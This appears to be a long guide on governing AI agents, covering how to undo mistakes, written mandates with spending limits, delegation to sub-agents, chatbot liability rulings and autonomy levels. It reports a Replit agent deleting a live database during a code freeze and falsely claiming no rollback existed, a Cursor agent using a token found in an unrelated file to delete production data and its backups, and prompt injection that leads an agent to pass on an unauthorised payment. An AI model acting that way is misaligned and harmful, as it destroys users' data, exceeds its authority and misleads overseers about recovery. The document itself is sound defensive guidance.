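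Versioned records make repairs quicker. If the database keeps each earlier value with its date and author, an employee can restore one wrong address without disturbing the rest. Restoring a whole file or database can also undo changes that should stay. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A merge that compared the versions preserved it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

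In another of their experiments, the agent created a database table and someone else later added a row to it. Removing the table also removed the row, but a tester who only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect restoration, because the two were identical. This shows that a restoration test should include work that somebody did after the mistake. The experiments used small artificial files and databases, and the edits came one after another, so they don't show how often such losses happen in companies.

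Backups are the last resort for recovering deleted data. They should be stored separately, somewhere the agent's credentials don't give access to, or one bad command can destroy both the data and its backup.

Some actions cannot be rolled back, only compensated for. The Saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987, splits a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating action. Suppose a shop's agent reserves a lamp, charges the customer and then fails to book a courier. The software works backwards, refunding the customer before cancelling the reservation. The customer's bank statement still shows the charge and the refund, so the earlier state is not fully restored.

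*POLAR* (Kang, Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two adaptations of this approach for AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work. An AI model generates this recovery logic, so a company should test the compensating actions as carefully as the original ones. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions taken so that it can reverse them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensating would be prohibitively burdensome.

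### Many small changes, and the same change twice

An organisation that assesses actions one at a time can miss how the repair work adds up. For example, an agent might tidy 400 customer addresses a day and get 2 per cent of them wrong. Correcting one takes a minute, so a reviewer would reasonably call the action reversible. If nobody notices for thirty days, 240 of the 12,000 changed addresses will be wrong. Unless the log narrows the search, somebody has to check them all, which takes 200 hours at a minute each. Restoring a month-old backup would be quicker, but it would undo the 11,760 correct changes and everything staff and customers had entered since.

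The reviewer should therefore apply the time test both to a single change and to the largest batch the agent could complete before anyone noticed. In this example, checking a sample of fifty addresses a day would probably reveal the problem within the first week, when there were far fewer records to search.

Retries cause a different problem. The refunding agent sends the payment system a request to refund £40. The payment system issues the refund, but its reply gets lost. After a minute without a reply, the harness reports a timeout and the agent sends the request again. The customer receives £80, although each request was correct and within the agent's limit.

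The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller attaches to a request. If the payment system receives the same reference again, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. The harness should build the reference from something stable, such as the order number and the return being refunded. If the model makes up a new reference for each attempt, the payment system will treat a retry as a new refund. If a system doesn't support these keys, the harness can check whether the first attempt succeeded before sending another.

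Restoring the agent itself can also make it repeat an action. Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's working state, so that it can resume after a crash. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes this internal state from the changes the agent has made to the world, because rolling back one does not roll back the other. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before the refund has no record of paying it and may pay it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects separately and uses that record to restrict what the restored agent may retry.

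### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building with it. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent's experiments ran on the live records.

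The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback included database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who believed the false answer would have started rebuilding the records by hand, which could have turned a short repair into a long one. Whoever restores the data therefore needs instructions from a source other than the agent.

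Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and applies them only after the user approves.

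Users should know the limits of the rollback button before an emergency. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the development database. Restoring live data requires a separate procedure. A rollback also removes everything the user did after the chosen point. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

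A deletion in April 2026 had worse consequences. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups on the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

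Crane noticed the deletion quickly and alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the repair took much longer. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and by Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By the following Monday it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

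The deletion fails the time test even though the data came back, because the harm to the rental firms began in less than a day and the full repair took about three days. The delay also created more work. PocketOS had restored its old backup, which lacked the newest customers, but the payment company was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks. When the original data returned, somebody presumably had to merge it with the bookings entered over the weekend.

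Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it through the dashboard, but a deletion through the API, which software uses, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane detected the deletion in ten minutes, so the delay would have left ample time to undo it. An assessor who had tested deletion only in the dashboard would have recorded it as reversible, even though the agent could delete immediately through the API.

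Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own backups. Crane evidently could not count on them that weekend. If a provider cannot say how long recovery from its backup will take, the customer has no repair time to use in the test.

### The reversibility questions and the evidence for them

A report that a backup "completed" shows only that the software copied something. To find out whether the copy is usable, somebody has to restore it to a separate place, time the restoration from the first call for help, and ask a person who knows the data whether anything is missing. For each action that needs approval, Zeltser recommends naming who can undo it if it is wrong. That person is a sensible choice to run the restoration test. The questions below need an answer for each action class in each system.

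| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What can the agent change, and by which routes? | Its permissions sorted by what the system keeps, with the dashboard and the API tested separately |
| What does each action set off elsewhere? | A list of the emails, payments and updates to other systems that follow automatically |
| How soon could the harm become lasting? | The earliest relevant event, such as the courier's collection or the moment a recipient reads the message |
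| How would anyone notice a mistake, and how long would it take? | The name and schedule of the check, including weekends, and the time staff took to notice a planted error |
| Who can undo it, and how? | Written steps from a source other than the agent, and a named role, with a deputy, that has the necessary permissions |
| When does the chance to undo it expire? | The retention period for bins, versions and backups, set against the longest gap between checks |
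| Can the agent destroy the means of recovery? | The result of trying to delete a test backup with every credential the agent holds or could find |
| What happens to work that people have done since? | A restoration test that includes a later change by somebody else |
| What if the agent repeats the action? | A repair estimate for the largest unnoticed batch, and a test in which the first reply gets lost |
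| Who last tested the restoration, and when? | A dated record with the tester's name, what came back, what was missing and how long it took |

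## Authority: the mandate, its limits and its expiry

A mandate is a written grant of authority to a tool. It records the tool's purpose, permitted actions, limits and expiry date, and the person who granted the authority. A shop may know what its refund agent can access and how to reverse each refund, but it still needs to decide which refunds the agent may issue and record that decision in the mandate. Without a mandate, the agent can in practice do anything its permissions allow.

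### What a mandate contains

Holmström (2026) offers a template for such a document, called a "delegation contract", in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*. The contract is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and covers one agent in one workflow.

The purpose should name a specific task. Holmström considers "help with customer support" too broad and prefers a task such as using approved articles to draft replies to billing inquiries. The technology news site ITWeb gives the example "Resolve customer complaints quickly", which leaves open whether the agent should explain the returns policy, offer a replacement or pay a refund. In April 2026 the company Andon Labs gave an agent in San Francisco a shop lease, $100,000 and one instruction, to make a profit. Thoughtworks reports that the agent tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a botched form, that it failed to schedule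 staff for opening day, and that nobody had written down who was responsible for the agent.

A list of forbidden actions is useful alongside a list of permitted ones because it settles borderline cases in advance. For example, an agent with authority to resolve complaints might seem free to offer a voucher unless the mandate forbids it. The mandate should also limit the people and organisations the agent may deal with. An agent that can issue a £40 refund should be able to send it only to the card used for the purchase, because sending it to a stranger's account would be theft.

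Holmström's template has a date for the next review, but the agent keeps running if everyone forgets it. An expiry date is stricter because the agent stops even if everyone forgets the date, and the lapse is noticed when somebody complains.

Some events should reopen the mandate before it expires. Holmström lists changes to the model, prompt, data sources, connected systems or company policy, as well as incidents and shifts in how often staff overrule the agent. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its instructions, model and tools, so that any change would invalidate the credentials. This is still a research direction, so for now somebody has to check the agent against its mandate.

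ITWeb recommends that a named business owner approve the purpose, limits and risks, and that technical staff maintain the controls. The person who approves an agent cannot give it more authority than they have. A shop manager who may approve refunds up to £200 cannot authorise an agent to issue refunds of £500.

Suppose the shop normally pays about ten refunds a day, averaging £30. Its mandate might look like this:

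| Item | Terms | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund customers whose goods arrived broken or never arrived | The agent's instructions, and a weekly check of twenty cases by staff |
| Permitted actions | Read the order named in the complaint, refund the card that paid for it, send an approved reply | Permissions in each system, and reply templates in the harness |
| Forbidden actions | Offer discounts or compensation, change customer records, use sub-agents | The same templates, and the absence of any tool for the rest |
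| Counterparties | Customers who paid for an order in the last 90 days, at the email address on that order | The harness, using the order database |
| Value limits | £50 per refund, the price paid per order, £600 in any 24 hours, £10,000 in any 30 days | The payment system |
| Volume limits | 20 refunds and 60 emails in any 24 hours | The payment and mail systems |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, without automatic renewal | Credentials that expire on the same day |
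| Reopened by | A new model, prompt, tool or returns policy, or a refund to the wrong person | The customer service manager |
| Granted by | The finance director, 4 January 2027 | Her signature |

The specimen and its third column are a synthesis. The column shows which terms software enforces and which depend on the model following its instructions or on a person remembering to check.

### Why limits must be cumulative

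Suppose the mandate contained only the £50 limit. A fault, or a fraudster with a well-worded complaint, leads the agent to issue 1,500 refunds of £40 in a day, slightly more than one a minute. The shop loses £60,000, although every refund is within the limit. With the daily limit in the specimen, the payment system would stop after fifteen refunds, a total of £600.

The agent could also lose money slowly. At £600 a day, an unnoticed fault would cost £18,000 in 30 days, so the specimen also has a monthly limit, which would stop the agent on the seventeenth day. The limit per order caps the total refunded if a customer claims three times for the same lamp. Emails and record changes have no price, so they need a limit on number instead.

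The shop can also use the daily limit to work out how much it could lose before anyone looks. If nobody checks refunds between Friday evening and Monday morning, the agent could reach the limit three times and pay out £1,800. If the shop cannot afford that, it can lower the limit or have someone check on Saturday.

A limit can fail because of how the total is counted. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can pay out £600 just before and another £600 just after, which is why the specimen refers to any 24 hours. If the shop runs five copies of the agent and each keeps its own total, the real limit is £3,000. Even a shared total can fail when two requests arrive together. If the agent has already paid out £540, either of two £40 refunds alone would bring the total to £580, but together they bring it to £620. The payment system should therefore reserve the amount before it approves the refund.

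A cumulative limit will sometimes block legitimate refunds. If a batch of badly packed lamps produces 35 complaints in a day, staff will have to handle some of them. The interruption is still useful, because someone at the shop should know about the packing problem.

Limits like these work because money and emails are easy to count. They don't restrict what an agent could reveal by combining several documents, which is a harder problem.

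### Why a prompt cannot enforce a limit

ITWeb warns that a spending limit in the agent's instructions is of little use if the payment system would let a larger payment through. Surapani and colleagues explain that a model follows its instructions most of the time but not always, that nobody can verify how it will respond to every hostile message, and that its compliance leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to examine. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions and recommend it as a first filter.

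A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If a planted instruction worked 2 per cent of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent fifty complaints would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A daily refund limit is especially hard to enforce through a prompt. If the agent handles each complaint in a fresh session, the model has no record of the refunds it proposed earlier in the day. It could try to follow the instruction "never refund more than £600 a day" and still exceed the limit.

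The payment system can keep the total, but it cannot check whether the lamp was broken. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. A check close to the money is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task. The shop therefore needs both. The harness can compare the request with the complaint and the order, and the payment system can refuse anything over the limit, even if the harness has approved it.

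If the payment provider offers no daily limit, the shop can pay refunds from a separate account, like petty cash, and put £600 into it each morning. The agent cannot overspend as long as that account has no overdraft and the agent has no credential for the main account.

The shop's agent may refund only goods that arrived broken or never arrived. No payment system can check that, but the rule still matters because staff can use it to judge the weekly sample and to decide whether the agent has exceeded its authority. Thoughtworks, which also wants software to enforce spending limits, therefore goes too far in claiming that legal constraints "do not exist" unless someone can translate them into running code.

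A tester should check the limits by sending requests straight to the payment system with the agent's credential. If the requests went through the agent, the model might decline them and leave the limits untested. The tester uses dummy orders to request a £51 refund, a second refund on a fully refunded order, a refund to a different card and a 21st refund within 24 hours. The payment system should refuse all four and record why.

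### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, usually called a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading, and the sub-agent pays with its own valid credential.

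They propose seven requirements for preventing such failures and apply them to an agent that books a flight to Tokyo. The user allows up to $1,500, and a sub-agent finds a fare of $847.

| Requirement | What it demands | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | A verified chain from each action back to a person | The payment service can verify which sub-agent is asking and for whom |
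| R2 Explicit delegation | A grant that software can check without interpreting it | The sub-agent's authority covers this booking only |
| R3 Monotonic attenuation | No agent passes on more authority than it received | The sub-agent cannot spend over $1,500 or choose another destination |
| R4 Aggregation bounds | A limit on what the agent may learn by combining sources | Little risk, since there is one transaction |
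| R5 Temporal validity | Authority that ends with the task and that somebody can revoke | If the user cancels midway, the sub-agent can no longer pay |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | An independent check before each action | Something other than the model checks the amount, destination and card |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | Records that the agent cannot alter and that lead back to a person | The user can trace the charge to the original request |

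The requirements come from a narrative review, and Surapani and colleagues do not claim the set is complete. They found no standard way to meet R2, R3 or R5 in this example.

Under R3, authority may shrink as it passes along a chain of agents but may never grow. One way to achieve this is with a macaroon, a token that lets its holder add conditions but lets nobody remove them. Suppose the shop's main agent has a token for refunds of up to £50 until 31 March. It adds "order 4471 only" and "for the next ten minutes" and gives the result to a sub-agent. The payment system checks every condition before it pays, so the sub-agent cannot refund a different order. This works only if the payment system can interpret the conditions. Many products have no similar mechanism. For example, Surapani and colleagues found that when one agent calls another in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, it uses the permissions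 of its general role rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated.

Even if no sub-agent has more authority than the main agent, their combined authority can exceed it. If the main agent may issue £600 in refunds a day and gives three sub-agents the same limit, the three could together refund £1,800 a day. All their refunds have to count towards the same £600 limit as the main agent's.

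If the finance director withdraws the mandate, every sub-agent should also lose its authority, including any that the main agent started a minute earlier. The payment system can ensure this by checking, before each refund, that the original mandate is still valid. A system that checks only the token will accept it until it expires, so a ten-minute token could allow up to ten more minutes of refunds. Revoking sub-agents, stored data and unfinished requests together when a task changes is an unsolved problem, according to Surapani and colleagues. A shop with one simple agent can avoid most of this by forbidding sub-agents, as the specimen does.

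### What outsiders may believe the agent can promise

Customers don't see the mandate. If the agent promises a customer £400 by email, the payment system will block the payment, but the customer will still have the promise in writing.

Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Actual authority is what the organisation has permitted. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do because of what the organisation has said or done. A company that appoints a purchasing director may have to honour an order she places with a supplier, even if it had privately forbidden it.

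It is less clear whether apparent authority applies to software. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) treats it as an analogy that may hold even if a chatbot cannot technically be an agent. The law firm warns that presenting a chatbot as official in any way makes it more likely that the chatbot can bind the company. Thoughtworks claims that the doctrine applies "identically" to AI agents, so an agent titled "VP of Procurement" has more apparent authority than a "Junior Clerk" with the same permissions.

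The rulings so far rest on other grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but received no refund.

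The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation and did not find that the chatbot had apparent authority or had made a contract. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

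On 12 May 2026, a higher court in Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result under a different law. It ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, the company had not made this claim elsewhere on its website. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial practice under unfair competition law, and would have done so even if the company had supplied the chatbot only with correct data. The ruling is not final because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper (2026) reads this case and another as early signs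 that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other web content.

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in a statement on the law of England and Wales, also concluded that businesses cannot avoid responsibility for false information simply because a chatbot produced it. The statement is not law, although English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other subjects.

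City News Service reports that a Chinese court rejected a claim based on a chatbot's offer to pay a user 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong, holding that AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent. The user had sued the developer of an AI platform, not a business that used the chatbot to serve its customers, so a shop whose own agent promises a refund has little reason to rely on the ruling.

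None of these rulings settles whether an AI agent can bind a company through apparent authority, but a company can lose a case on other grounds. The shop should therefore limit what the agent may promise as well as what it may pay. The harness could insert the refund amount into the email only after the payment system confirms it, and hold any message in which the model has written its own sum or discount. Thoughtworks also recommends a notice that the agent is a digital assistant with limited powers. That may affect what a customer can reasonably believe, but the shop shouldn't depend on it, since Air Canada lost despite a link to the correct policy.

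### Does success at one step justify the next?

Holmström argues that months of good draft replies are weak evidence that an agent is ready to issue refunds. AI models can handle one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same, and neighbouring steps in a workflow look especially alike because they share a screen and a vocabulary. He therefore wants a new decision, with its own evidence, each time an agent receives more authority. He also warns that authority can grow without any decision, for instance when someone adds a "send" button beside the agent's drafts.

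In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less accurate at a managerial task beyond the model's abilities. The model dates from 2023 and was helping people rather than acting alone. The experiment shows that a model's abilities can be uneven, but not how uneven they are in current agents. Holmström does not test whether delegation contracts reduce losses.

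A made-up example shows why the warning is still sensible. Suppose an agent drafts replies to 1,000 complaints, of which 970 are routine and 30 involve hardship or a disputed charge. If it makes 5 mistakes in the routine cases and 15 in the others, it is right 98 per cent of the time overall but wrong in half of the difficult cases. A manager who saw only the overall figure could give it authority over the refunds it handles worst.

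Even for a model with no such gaps, the same error rate can be acceptable for drafting and too high for refunds, because a wrong refund costs more than a wrong draft. Success at drafting is some evidence that an agent can handle refunds, since an agent that misreads complaints will also pay the wrong refunds. That evidence justifies testing the agent on refunds, but not letting it pay them.

Holmström does not require a contract for casual uses in which a person substantially reviews the result, and he considers one necessary but insufficient for high-stakes work such as safety-critical control. His billing example requires the agent to stop when an invoice has no matching ledger entry, which ordinary software can check, and when confidence is low. The second condition is weaker if the model supplies the confidence score, because the safeguard then depends on the model recognising its own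 mistakes.

The shop can get better evidence by testing the next step directly. For a month, the agent proposes a refund for each complaint while an employee decides the amount without seeing the proposal. The shop then compares the two amounts, counting the difficult cases separately.

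## Levels of delegation from read-only to autonomous execution

The shop's mandate lets its agent issue refunds of up to £50, but the shop could still require an employee to approve each refund first. A delegation level records how much of a permitted action the agent may carry out without a person deciding. The five levels below, numbered 0 to 4, combine several published scales.

| Level | What the tool does | What the person does | What must be in place first |
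|---|---|---|---|
| **0 Read-only** | Finds and shows information | Makes every decision and every change | An access inventory, and a check that everyone who sees the answers may see the sources |
| **1 Draft or recommend** | Prepares a change or suggests one | Decides, then makes the change | A person who knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake, and no permission for the tool to act |
| **2 Act after approval** | Makes the change once a person accepts it | Accepts or refuses each action | An approval gate in software that the tool cannot bypass, and a reviewer with time to check |
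| **3 Act within limits** | Acts alone inside set limits and passes other cases to a person | Sets the limits and handles the exceptions | Limits in software, a tested way to undo mistakes, and someone on duty with stop-authority |
| **4 Autonomous execution** | Handles the whole task alone | Checks afterwards and steps in if something looks wrong | Everything required for level 3, monitoring that finds mistakes in time, and a senior manager who accepts the remaining risk |

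### One supplier's record at five levels

Suppose the shop buys its lamps from a firm called Brightwell. An email arrives in Brightwell's name, asking the shop to update its supplier record with a new delivery contact and bank account. The request may be genuine, but fraudsters send emails like this too.

At level 0, the agent finds Brightwell's record and shows it to a purchasing clerk beside the email. At level 1, it also drafts the new entries and points out that the sender's address differs by one letter from the address on file. The clerk phones Brightwell and types in any changes herself. A mistake in the draft does no harm unless she copies it.

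At level 2, the agent submits the changes and the accounts software holds them until the clerk accepts or refuses them. The software must then write exactly what she accepted. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets this as a test for a fictional banking assistant, whose payment service must reject a payment if the payee changes after the client approves it.

At level 3, the shop allows the agent to change contacts, so it enters the new delivery contact immediately but passes the bank account change to the clerk. At level 4, it makes both changes itself. On Friday the shop pays a £6,000 invoice into the new account. If the email was fraudulent, the next monthly audit finds the change after the money has gone. Even at level 4, the agent's mandate does not allow it to pay invoices or delete suppliers.

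Lenny Zeltser, the source of the five action classes in the section on reversibility, explains his own scale in an article for the security training organisation SANS. He places the biggest jump in authority between approving each action and letting the AI act within limits (levels 2 and 3 here).

Some organisations approve a whole plan at once. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, gives this practice its own level in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026). In his example, a person approves a plan to reorganise some code, and the AI then makes dozens of changes alone. On the scale used here, the level depends on what the plan specifies. If the clerk approves a list of forty records with the old and new values, she has accepted every change and the agent is at level 2. If she approves a plan to "bring the supplier records up to date", the agent chooses the changes and is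 at level 3.

Higher levels usually need approval from more senior people. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorise an AI that asks before each action, while one that works with minimal supervision would need an executive's approval. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at the pharmaceutical company MSD, which sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those in the middle go through an impact assessment. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until the software is in place.

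### How the published scales differ

These scales descend from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on how people and computers share control of undersea machines. Most recent scales have four or five steps, and the differences between them are not obvious at first.

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, citing a scale published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. That scale, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, names each level after the user's role. A third scale comes from a group at ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines five Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, and also summarises the Knight levels. Cuneo and colleagues call their scale Risk-Aligned Independence Levels, or RAIL. The table shows roughly where each scale's levels fall.

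| Level here | IMDA | Knight Institute | Zheng and colleagues | Cuneo and colleagues | Zeltser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 Read-only** | No equivalent | No equivalent | A1, hands on | 0, Assist | No equivalent (L0 means no AI) |
| **1 Draft or recommend** | Agent proposes, human operates | L1, operator | A2, instructions on | 1, Recommend | L1, Advisory |
| **2 Act after approval** | Agent and human collaborate | L1, operator, or L2, collaborator | A3, eyes on | 2, Act with Approval | L2, Supervised |
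| **3 Act within limits** | Agent operates, human approves | L3, consultant, or L4, approver | A3, eyes on, or A4, mind on | 3, Bounded Autonomous | L3, Conditional |
| **4 Autonomous execution** | Agent operates, human observes | L5, observer | A5, mind off | 4, High-Authority Autonomous | L4, Independent |

The numbers alone are therefore unreliable. At level 2, a person approves every consequential action in RAIL, every action in Zeltser's scale, and a plan in Reavis's. At A2, the agent may only advise. If a vendor offers the shop a "level 2" agent, the shop should ask what happens between the agent's decision and the change to the record.

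The names can also mislead. The Knight Institute's "approver" is at L4 because the user approves only high-consequence actions and the agent does everything else alone. IMDA's lowest degree is called "Agent proposes, human operates", which suggests that a person makes the change, as at level 1. But in its description, the human reviews and approves every agent action, which would also fit level 2.

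These mismatches arise partly because the scales measure different things. The IMDA and Knight scales describe supervision, meaning what the person does while the agent works. RAIL and the Allowed Autonomy Levels describe permission. Cuneo and colleagues state that RAIL does not measure capability, maturity or risk, and that the full list of permitted actions takes precedence over the level. Zeltser's levels combine permission and supervision: each specifies what the AI may do and when a person checks it.

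Zheng and colleagues rate capability on a separate scale, C1 to C5, which sets a ceiling on the autonomy an organisation may allow. They describe two systems that ExxonMobil keeps one level below that ceiling. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and starts repair jobs. It is capable of A4 but runs at A3 because an ungoverned repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out tasks at A3 but only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The paper shows that a company can make these decisions separately, but it does not measure whether doing so reduced mistakes.

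The ceiling works less well for simple tools. A program that orders more bulbs when stock falls below ten cannot reason or plan, so it would probably belong at C1 and could go no higher than A1. Yet a shop might sensibly let it order alone, up to a small sum. The paper itself allows a less capable system more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling.

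Reversibility is another difference. At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the harm. A3 appears twice in the table because it can include both an agent that waits for approval and one that makes reversible changes without it. Zeltser keeps reversibility out of the definitions and treats it as a reason for choosing a level. That suits the questionnaire better, because staff can then tell from the level whether to expect an approval request.

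Each level in the questionnaire is a permission to act with the required supervision. Evidence that a tool or agent is capable can justify its level but does not determine it.

### Why one agent needs several levels

A single level for the supplier agent would either let it change bank accounts alone or make the clerk approve every new delivery contact.

Zeltser addresses this with the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Each class of action gets its own level. In the SANS article, an agent that removes phishing messages may read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each deletion. RAIL also keeps separate conditions for each action. The fictional banking assistant is at RAIL 2 because the client approves each payment, but it can look up account information without asking. Someone who knew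 only the RAIL level might expect the assistant to request approval for every lookup.

The level also depends on the workflow, because the same kind of action can have very different consequences from one job to another. An email that confirms a supplier's new delivery contact is less risky than one that answers an angry customer, though both belong to the send class.

Dayos set its helpdesk agent's autonomy by ticket type. According to IMDA, the agent closes about 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to act on 30 per cent, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent to people. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks. Dayos regards everything the agent does on the automated tickets as reversible, including password resets and access requests, but that is doubtful if an impostor asks for the reset. The agent closes such a ticket when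 the user confirms the result, which an impostor would do. The impostor could then read the victim's email before the reviewer sees the ticket.

A row in the matrix also names the person who answers for the AI's actions, the gate at which someone can approve or reverse them, the remaining risk and the events that reopen the decision. The shop's row might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
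| Workflow | Update supplier records from emailed requests |
| Autonomy | **Read:** level 3, the record of the supplier named in the email. **Write:** level 3 for delivery contacts, level 2 for phone numbers and bank accounts. **Send:** level 3, a fixed confirmation to the address on file. **Spend and delete:** no permission |
| Accountable person | The head of purchasing |
| Gate | The accounts software holds changes to phone numbers and bank accounts until the clerk accepts them |
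| Residual risk | The clerk accepts a fraudulent account. The software limits the loss by paying nothing into a changed account for five working days |
| Reevaluation trigger | One wrong bank account, two wrong contacts in a quarter, a new model or prompt, and in any case 30 June 2027 |

Reading is at level 3 in this row because the agent opens records without asking. Level 0 is for workflows in which the agent only reads.

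The write class needed splitting because its actions carry different risks. The clerk verifies a new bank account by phoning the number on file, so changing a phone number is riskier than changing a delivery contact, even though both look harmless. A fraudster could change Brightwell's phone number in March and its bank account in April, then answer the clerk's call himself. Before the shop lets an agent change a record, it has to consider what other people use that record for.

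### A rule for assigning a level

The following rule is a synthesis. It starts from the level the workflow's owner requests and lowers it whenever a check fails.

1. Write down one action, its class, its workflow and the requested level.
2. Estimate how long it would take to notice and repair a mistake. If the harm would become lasting before then, allow no more than level 2.
3. Find out whether outsiders can write any text that the agent reads. If they can, allow no more than level 3, and no more than level 2 unless software would keep the loss acceptable even if the model obeyed the outsider.
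4. Check what enforces the limits. If they exist only in the prompt, allow no more than level 2. If the approval gate also exists only in the prompt, allow no more than level 1 and remove the agent's permission to act.
5. Check the rota. When nobody who can stop the tool is on duty, allow no more than level 2, so that actions wait for a person.
6. Record the lowest level reached and the check that led to it.

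Suppose the head of purchasing requests level 3 for both of Brightwell's changes. If the bank account is wrong, the shop will probably find out when Brightwell asks about its unpaid invoice, perhaps a month later. The five-day hold on payments will have ended long before that, so the bank account change fails the check in step 2 and drops to level 2.

A wrong delivery contact might lead the shop to waste a phone call before the clerk finds the error in the weekly check. Outsiders write the emails, but the software prevents the agent from changing anything else on its own, so the action stays at level 3. On Sundays, when nobody is on duty, new contacts wait until Monday.

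The rule sets maximum levels instead of deducting one level for each failed check. With deductions, a request for level 4 with one failed check would end at level 3, and the agent could still make an irreversible change alone. Owners might also learn to request more autonomy than they wanted.

If the shop records the decisive check, it can see what it would have to improve. In the SANS example, the phishing agent can handle routine removals alone once the messages go to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. The shop could likewise notify Brightwell's old contact of every change to the bank account, so that the contact has a chance to object during the five-day hold. It would then have to measure how quickly suppliers respond and repeat all the checks.

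Zheng and colleagues also work downwards, but they start from the highest level the system's capability allows and lower it until the organisation finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign. Starting from the requested level is closer to least privilege, because a capable agent gets no more autonomy than somebody has asked for.

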